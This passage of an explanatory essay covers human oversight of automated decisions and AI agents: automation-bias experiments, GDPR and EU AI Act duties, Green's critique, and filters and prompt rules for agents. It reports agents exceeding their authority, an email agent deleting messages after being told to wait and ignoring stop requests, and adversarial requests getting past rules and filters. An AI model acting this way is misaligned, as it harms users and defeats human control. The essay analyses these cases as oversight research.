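*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises another experiment from 2023 that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they said came from a new AI product. The product did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that was wrong on 30% of scans might soon lose its users' trust.

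*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study from actual patient care in which software had wrongly read electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They therefore caught about three in four errors, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Clinicians can look at both the trace and the patient, whereas the testers had a single line of text in an unfamiliar project. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks, people and stakes all differed.

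More recent work has found the same pattern outside medicine as in the knee scans. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The study asked 416 people, some working alone and others with an AI assistant, to judge an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 62.5% for people working alone and 61.7% or 64.5% for those with one of two assistants. But people working alone caught 36.7% of the mistakes, while those with an assistant caught 20.6%. The assistants made people better at confirming right answers and worse at finding wrong ones. An organisation that gives its reviewers an AI assistant would miss this if it measured only their overall accuracy.

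### Explanations that persuade without informing

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help reviewers find the flaws in bad AI recommendations. In a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, 72 experts and 156 community reviewers screened 48 entries to a competition on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail an entry, and some saw both the recommendation and the model's written reasons.

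Reviewers with either kind of AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The written reasons made no clear difference on objective criteria, such as whether an entry met a factual requirement. On subjective criteria, reviewers followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts and non-experts responded alike. The model produces its reasons the same way it produces the rest of its text, so they don't necessarily describe how it arrived at the recommendation.

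Following advice more often improves decisions if the advice is good. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports that both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it, but that adding reasons to the recommendations brought no further gain. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the 2026 revision, recommendations without reasons improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Reviewers who read the reasons were less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong, and they rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts wanted to advance. The panel's opinion is a less secure standard of correctness than a surgical diagnosis, but it was the same for every group.

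Medical experiments provide little more evidence that explanations help. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports on a 2023 randomised experiment in which deliberately biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In August 2026, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* described new research with primary care doctors and laypeople in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

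Reviewers don't always defer to a machine, however. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts reviewed recommended grades for student work. The recommendations were identical, but some experts believed they came from an AI and others believed they came from a human grader. Those who thought they were overseeing an AI intervened more when a grade seemed too harsh, and what Parker calls an "equity gap" was 22% larger among them.

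The label alone made reviewers intervene more. Both groups had the same student work, so at least one group corrected the grades by the wrong amount. More intervention therefore doesn't necessarily mean better oversight, since a reviewer who distrusts every machine may be no better at telling errors from correct outputs than one who trusts every machine.

### What raises the catch rate

Organisations have many suggested remedies but much less evidence about which ones work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that they mostly recommended remedies without pooling evidence of their effects. Individual experiments have tested several remedies.

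Warnings appear to do little to help reviewers catch AI errors. Before the knee-scan experiment, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system when its stated confidence was low. Its errors still misled them most often on the low-confidence scans.

Paying people for accuracy helps more. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought the AI's advice less often, followed it less and answered more accurately. They also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less than people who had no AI. A shop could pay its clerk for making correct decisions instead of for clearing requests, but it would first need a way to tell which decisions were correct.

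Changing what the reviewer sees may also help. In experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch, people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only an estimate of how likely it was to be right. But SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that, in the revised paper, the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also dropped their original title, which referred to a "persuasion paradox", and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

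An explanation seems most useful when it makes the answer easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research in which changing the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation could reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. The shop's clerk would have to do some work to verify the explanation "the customer returned the goods", but could check a link to the warehouse scan in a few seconds.

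How much reviewers check seems to matter. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, found that how intensively people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. In the MIT Solve experiment, reviewers who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it. The second result is only a correlation, and people who already doubt a recommendation have more reason to look into it.

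Anthropic's trial gives a rough idea of how much shorter sessions would help with habituation. If the whole decline came from habituation, and every tester had performed as well as testers did early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. That would be a worthwhile gain, but more than 80% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Tiredness and repetition therefore explain only a small part of the failures. Some testers may have read a command without recognising the danger, a problem that rest would not have fixed.

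A more radical remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee-scan experiment estimated the effect of withholding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where its output was least reliable. The number of readings in which it misled a clinician would fall by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, while the number in which it corrected one would fall by only 3.2%. Total errors would fall by 8.6%, from 290 to 265. No clinician worked under this arrangement. For the withheld scans, the researchers substituted each clinician's earlier answers without AI. They also chose which scans to withhold using the same data on which they measured the benefit, which tends to exaggerate it.

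*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that withholding predictions improved joint performance when the human was better at the task than the machine, but that showing every prediction was preferable when the machine was better. The shop would therefore need to know whether its clerk or its agent is better at spotting fraud before deciding whether to hide the agent's recommendation. It could find out by placing some known frauds among the real requests.

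## Laws that require a human in the decision

Several laws rely on human reviewers to protect people from bad automated decisions, although reviewers often miss a system's errors. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act will require certain AI systems to allow human oversight, and British law now uses a test of "meaningful human involvement".

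A $40 refund is probably too small for any of these rules to apply, but all three sets can apply to a refusal of credit. Suppose the shop also sells cameras on credit. It buys a score for each applicant from a company whose software estimates how likely the person is to pay, and a clerk then accepts or refuses the application.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can demand human intervention,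 give their point of view and contest the decision.

If software refuses credit alone under one of the exceptions, the customer can ask for a human to intervene afterwards. If a clerk takes part in the decision itself, the decision may fall outside Article 22 because it is no longer *solely* automated. This gives the shop a reason to employ a clerk who refuses credit whenever the score is low.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in the SCHUFA case makes that tactic less useful. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual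 decisions.

The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and all sides accepted that the calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

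The Court also worried about a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, and the bank generally could not provide it because it did not have it.

The Court considered how far the outcome depended on the score, not how carefully anyone at the bank had reviewed OQ's application. By this reasoning, if the shop's clerk refuses almost everyone with a low score, the scoring company is making automated decisions, even though every refusal goes through the clerk. The clerk is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal definition, but they note that this does not settle what counts as a decision in law. Credit scores remain lawful if one of the exceptions applies and the required safeguards are in place.

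Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. The Court set no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. Clerks can agree with a score often because it is good or because they are careless, so the ruling is useful for detecting dependence on a score but not for measuring the quality of a review.

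*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a technical report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), goes further. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess whether suspects were likely to reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The report proposes that organisations should presume a process is automated, and apply effective oversight to it, when reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations. The EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation, so this presumption doesn't bind a court. If the shop adopted the presumption anyway, it would have to find out what its clerk added to the score before treating the clerk as a safeguard.

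### Five abilities in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. The shop's credit software would normally be high-risk, but its refund agent probably would not be.

*Article 14*, in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people the deployer assigns to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

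The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A clerk reviewing credit applications, for example, might need to know that the system's score is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country and have little credit history. The clerk would also need a way to notice if refusals doubled overnight.

Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than being able to resist it. Warnings did not protect the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment from this bias, and a training session on it might satisfy this part of Article 14 without changing any decisions.

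Reviewers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A score of 70 could mean that the customer has a 70% chance of paying in full or that the customer ranks above 70% of applicants. Even an attentive clerk who confuses the two will refuse the wrong people.

Human overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system at all. The shop's software therefore needs a working option to accept someone with a low score, but a clerk does not break the rule merely by never using it.

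Finally, they must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. What this means is fairly clear for a factory robot, but for credit software someone has to decide what happens to the applications already in the queue. Holding them for a person to review would probably be safe, but refusing them all would not.

This list of five abilities leaves out fitting intentions, one of the four conditions for an effective reviewer, so a clerk paid for speed could still have all five.

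Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. It can be enough that a clerk is able to reverse the software's refusals. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, the deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

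The Act's preamble also mentions a safeguard that does not depend on a reviewer's attention. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

### The deployer's choice of reviewer

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organizations must also monitor the systems, suspend the use of a system if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

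Authority granted on paper may not exist in practice. The EDPS describes how the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise British school-leavers' grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Less visibly, individual reviewers can lack authority because they are afraid to overrule a system that later turns out to have been right. If a shop disciplines its clerk for every accepted customer who fails to pay, but never for a wrongful refusal, the clerk probably no longer has real authority to overrule a refusal.

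Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a maximum workload for reviewers or specify how long a review should take. If a shop gives its clerk 200 applications an hour to review, a regulator could argue that the clerk lacks the necessary support. But the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include credit software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The regulation's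 stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change the wording of either article. However, they allow the Commission to limit how far Article 14 applies to some Annex I products if other EU product law already provides equivalent protection.

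A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a company that first sold a credit-scoring product in November 2027 could keep selling that version in 2028.

The EU has also softened a more general duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The separate requirement that reviewers of high-risk systems be competent remains, but has not yet taken effect. Until it does, people in the EU who are refused credit have to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

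### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". That wording appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the data protection legislation on law enforcement. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) describes the same test for other organisations. In practice, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

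Under the British test, a clerk who refuses everyone with a low score is not meaningfully involved, because the clerk adds nothing to the decision. The decision doesn't have to be traced back to the scoring company. The consequence is milder than in the EU, where a solely automated refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, the shop can usually let the software decide if it offers the required safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, as calling this "a right of challenge with safeguards". A shop in Britain therefore has less to gain from pretending that a person made the decision.

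The ICO published its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, in March 2026. It also reported on how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, the employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations were inconsistent in applying meaningful human involvement.

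### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 23 were laws or proposed laws. They include the GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions, Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State's demand for "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

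1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies assume.
2. The policies nonetheless make flawed and controversial systems acceptable.
3. The policies can therefore leave the public worse protected.

Most of the experiments on catch rates support the premise about reliability. Some reviewers did catch most errors, so the experiments don't show that people can't oversee machines at all. But a law that depends on reviewers works only if they perform well in ordinary offices, where few of the experiments took place. Green also found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. When they did cite research on how people use algorithms, they were usually expressing concern about over-reliance.

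The text of the laws partly supports the premise about acceptability. Many of them permit a system on the condition that a human oversees it, so oversight is clearly part of the justification for using it. But Green's conclusion depends on a claim that is harder to show, that governments would have rejected or repaired those systems if they could not have made human oversight a condition.

The effect of requiring human review depends on whether the algorithm would be used without it. Suppose a welfare office decides 1,000 claims. Its caseworkers would wrongly refuse 30 people, and a new algorithm would wrongly refuse 50. A reviewer who catches 20% of the algorithm's errors would reduce that to 40. If the office was going to use the algorithm anyway, requiring a reviewer saves 10 people from a wrongful refusal. But if legislators allowed the algorithm only because a human would review it,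 10 more people are wrongly refused than before.

Human oversight can also do harm that these numbers don't measure. Green says it creates a false sense of security, which can reduce scrutiny of the algorithm itself. If officials believe reviewers are catching the errors, they have less reason to find out why the algorithm makes them.

Green proposes moving the main safeguard to the point at which an agency decides whether to adopt a system, rather than abandoning human review or algorithms altogether. The agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. It would also have to show evidence that its planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm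 only after the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

In the welfare example, the office would have to discover the 20% catch rate before adopting the algorithm, and someone would have to justify 40 wrongful refusals, compared with 30 at present. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a deployer to publish such a comparison. Green's proposal would make approval a binding check on the whole system, but an approving body can also approve without real scrutiny if it lacks the time or expertise to examine the evidence. Its approval could also become outdated if, for example, an agency demonstrated good oversight with 20 cases a day per reviewer and later assigned each reviewer 100.

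### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that these policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto the people who operate it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, despite having little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

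The shop's clerk could easily be blamed for errors that the provider and the manager caused. Suppose the score is wrong for recent immigrants, the provider never disclosed this, and the shop gives the clerk 18 seconds per application. If a newspaper reports that the shop has refused hundreds of good customers, the manager can truthfully reply that a trained employee made every decision. Each refusal has the clerk's name on it, but the customer's file doesn't record the provider's choice of data or the workload the manager set.

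Blaming the clerk this way is unfair, and it also makes the shop less likely to fix the cause. The shop may retrain or replace the clerk but leave the score and the workload unchanged. The next clerk will then make the same mistakes.

The AI Act gives the clerk some protection from blame, because it places its duties on organisations. Under Article 26, the shop must choose a competent reviewer and give that person authority and support, so a clerk's lack of support is evidence that the shop failed in its duty. But the Act does not stop an employer from blaming the clerk internally, and newspapers and customers may also blame the clerk.

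### Replies to Green

One reply is that Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to intervene, not just to be present. Baum and Laux read the article this way and say the overseer must be genuinely prepared and able to act. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, agrees and reports that the Commission's draft guidelines apply similar reasoning to which systems count as high-risk. Under those guidelines, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who cannot in practice overturn its output.

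This reply contradicts the premise that oversight policies make flawed systems acceptable. If the shop's clerk cannot effectively oversee the credit software, the shop has broken the law, and the clerk's involvement does not make its use of the software legitimate. But the reply does not rebut the premise about reliability. If most reviewers cannot oversee these systems reliably, many high-risk systems could not lawfully operate, and regulators would be under pressure to accept less than effective oversight.

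Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also points out that a regulator can easily see that a company has assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer can catch an error. If regulators accept the paperwork as proof, a flawed system becomes acceptable after all. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether anyone tests the reviewers' performance.

Another reply is that a named reviewer gives people someone to appeal to. This mainly disputes the conclusion that the public ends up worse protected, since a reviewer who misses most errors unprompted may still correct them when someone complains. Appeals are easier in one important respect, because a customer who says "that unpaid bill belongs to someone else with my name" tells the clerk where to look and may supply evidence the software never had. Experiments in which reviewers had to find errors without such help provide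 little evidence of how well they would handle appeals.

Green's argument is compatible with much of this reply, because he defines human oversight as judgement exercised when an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, and appeals usually come later. A government could stop requiring a clerk to confirm every score and still keep a well-staffed appeals office. But appeals help only people who know something went wrong and have the time to pursue it. OQ knew about her score, and it still took a case in the EU's highest court to establish that Article 22 could apply to it.

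A more optimistic reply is that regulators can tighten these duties through standards and guidance. On this view, human reviewers are not inevitably unreliable. They may perform badly because organisations give them too many cases, too little information and the wrong incentives, and rules could change all of these. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already issued its *Human oversight guideline*, which is devoted to Article 14.

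The evidence on remedies only partly supports this reply, because paying people for accuracy helped but warnings mostly did not. Requiring more training would probably achieve little. A standard that limited workloads and required reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, measured under normal working conditions, would come closer to answering Green, because a company whose reviewers fell short would have to improve the review or stop relying on it.

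## Instructions, training and filters

A shop whose clerk overlooks bad refunds can also try to stop its agent from attempting them. If the owner wants no refund to exceed $100, they can write that rule into the system prompt, choose a model trained to be careful with money, or have a second model judge each refund before the shop pays it. None of these requires a person to look at every refund, but they can fail in different ways.

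### Three ways to keep refunds under $100

An instruction works only through the text the model receives. Suppose the shop adds "never refund more than $100" to the system prompt, and a customer asks for $140 back on a coat. If the model produces a tool call for $140 anyway, the software issues the refund. For the rule to hold, the instruction must still be in the text when the customer asks. The model must also apply it in less obvious cases, such as a request for two $70 refunds on the same coat, and follow it even if the customer pleads.

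Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model so that responses like the preferred ones become more likely. This produces general tendencies, such as following a company's rules or asking before spending money. The developer normally doesn't know about the shop's $100 limit when training the model, so training can make the agent more likely to obey the limit but cannot supply the number. Training works only if the people comparing responses preferred the right behaviour and the tendency carries over to situations unlike the training examples.

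A filter is a separate model or rule that checks what the agent is about to do. The shop's software holds the tool call "refund $140 on order 123" and sends it to the filter with the shop's rules and the order's history. The payment goes ahead only if the filter allows it. This doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but every refund must pass through the filter, and the filter must have the relevant facts, such as an earlier $70 refund on the same coat, and judge them correctly. A filter can therefore be a binding check, which an instruction or a trained disposition cannot be, but it may still allow bad refunds or block good ones.

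### How much a written rule helps

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured the effect of a written rule and of a filter on the same kinds of request. They built simulated businesses with rules much like the refund limit, such as "each transfer must not exceed $500". One model wrote both requests that the rules permitted and requests designed to lead an agent into breaking a rule. The filter was a smaller model that the researchers trained on examples of permitted and forbidden tool calls.

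In the results below, the first figure in each pair comes from businesses similar to those in the training data, and the second from less familiar ones.

| Arrangement | Rule-breaking requests that succeeded | Permitted requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Agent with the rules in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Filter before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
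| Filter after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The 98% is unsurprising, because the agent could not follow limits it had not been given, and the test used only requests that had already led such an agent to break them. About one in seven rule-breaking requests still succeeded when the rules were in the prompt, which is a more informative result. Training the filter more than halved the violations it let through, but also roughly doubled or tripled the share of permitted requests the filter blocked.

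These rates come from requests that test the rules, and a shop receives few of those. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refund requests exceed $100. At the first set of rates, the trained filter would let through about two of the 20 and block about 73 of the other 980. The shop would probably notice the blocked customers long before the overpayments, and might loosen the filter to block fewer of them.

Shang and colleagues did not test the filter on an agent that also had the rules in its prompt. If the filter and the agent failed independently, about 1.2% of the rule-breaking requests would get past both. The true share is probably higher, because a request that misleads one model may mislead another. Similarly, Anthropic's testers did unusually badly on the commands its classifier had missed.

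### Limits that nobody wrote down

Users rarely list everything an agent must not do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents stay within limits that are mostly implied. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and developed them into 286 simulated tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts the user's private code on the forum from the user's account.

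The researchers ran each task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised action possible in the simulation, so the result measures the models' own restraint. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

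Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They based the tasks on known failures, and each task contained some pressure to overstep, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut. Everyday tasks may contain much less pressure. However, the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had specified for each task, so they would have missed any others.

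Writing the limits down seems to help a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. It never went beyond the task when the prompt included the statement, but did in 17.1% of cases when the statement was removed. They suspect that an agent given an explicit statement checks its actions against the text instead of working out the limits itself. This is a good reason for a shop to write "never refund more than $100" rather than "be sensible about refunds", though the owner will not think of every limit in advance.

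Training may also have prepared the models better for attacks than for ordinary work. In matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues' agents exceeded their authority in 17.6% of runs with planted malicious instructions and in 23.5% of runs where the pressure was innocent. For example, a refund agent might resist an obvious fraudster but refund a whole order because a polite customer complained about one item.

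Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action.

### The same case, a different answer

An agent that obeys a rule once may not obey it the next time. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave three models the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation on a computer. Each model judged 150 proposed operations five times. Jing set the models' "temperature", which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero. Even so, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

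Suppose the refund agent declines a particular $140 request four times in five. A manager who tests that request once before launch will usually see it declined and may conclude that the rule works. If the manager tests it five times, there is only about a one-in-three chance that the agent will decline every time, so repeated testing is more likely to expose the problem.

Jing also reports that the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, but in the main results Jing counts a model's request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone might approve its own request. In a shop where a clerk answers such requests, asking for confirmation would be what the instruction required. The disagreement between repeated answers doesn't depend on that assumption. Some of it may be between asking and refusing, though, and either would stop the refund for the moment.

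### How small failure rates add up

Even a very reliable agent will probably break a rule eventually if it acts often enough. If the agent complies with probability *c* on each action, and the actions are independent, the probability that it complies on all *n* actions is *cⁿ*, so the probability of at least one breach is 1 − *cⁿ*. With 99.9% compliance and 1,000 actions, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

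| Compliance per action | At least one breach in 100 actions | In 1,000 actions | In 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the risk of any breach in 1,000 actions to 1%, an agent would have to comply about 99.999% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of mistakes. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who warned that a system with 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. By this arithmetic, such a system would make at least one error in about 64% of 20-step tasks.

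The number *n* should include only actions that could break the rule. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 refund requests exceed $100, an agent with 99.9% compliance on those requests has about a 2% chance of a breach. Counting all 1,000 would give 63%. The compliance rate must also come from requests over $100, because an agent's record on $15 refunds is weak evidence of how it handles a demand for $140.

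The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but real failures tend to cluster. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and framework, which gave 720 sets of three runs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of the sets would have contained at least one run that overstepped, but only 24.3% did. The agents evidently failed repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others.

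Clustering makes a breach less likely in any given period, but it can make the damage much worse when one happens. Two refund agents might each handle 1,000 large requests a day and break the rule once per 1,000 requests on average. The first fails at random, so it has at least one breach on 63% of days, usually only one or two. The second complies on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day it loses the rule and pays all 1,000 requests. The shop could test the second agent for a year and quite possibly see nothing wrong.

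Customers make independence even less realistic, because someone who discovers a wording that gets a $140 refund can use it again and tell others. The shop's compliance rate would then fall without any change to the agent, because more requests would be of the kind the agent handles badly.

### An email agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people can install on their own computers. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway. She sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. It had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety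 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the summary left out her instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, where compaction was presumably never needed. She wasn't certain of the whole explanation, though, and wondered whether she had missed an instruction when she earlier removed those telling the agent to be proactive.

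An experiment modelled on the incident makes her explanation plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent suggest deletions from an inbox under the same kind of instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them after compaction, when the researchers told it to continue.

The instruction was kept in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 that kept it (8%). Losing the instruction therefore seems to explain most of the deletions, but not all. When the researchers repeated the instruction just after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In at least one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which may have made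 the instruction look out of place.

Prohibitions seem especially likely to disappear. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A summary is usually meant to let the agent continue its task, and the agent can do that without knowing the prohibitions.

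Wang and colleagues also tried extracting such instructions and storing them separately from the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. The refund limit should be safe from this failure if the shop's software supplies the system prompt again after every compaction. A manager's mid-session message, such as "no refunds to this customer until I've checked", would not have this protection.

When Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone, she was again giving it instructions, which depended on the model's compliance, whereas shutting down the program did not. The agent later apologised and reported that it had saved a rule in its memory to get explicit approval before acting, but this rule was another instruction of the kind that had just failed.

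### Auto mode, a binding check with a fallible judge

Claude Code's auto mode is a harder case to assess, because its filter can actually stop the agent but can also decide wrongly.

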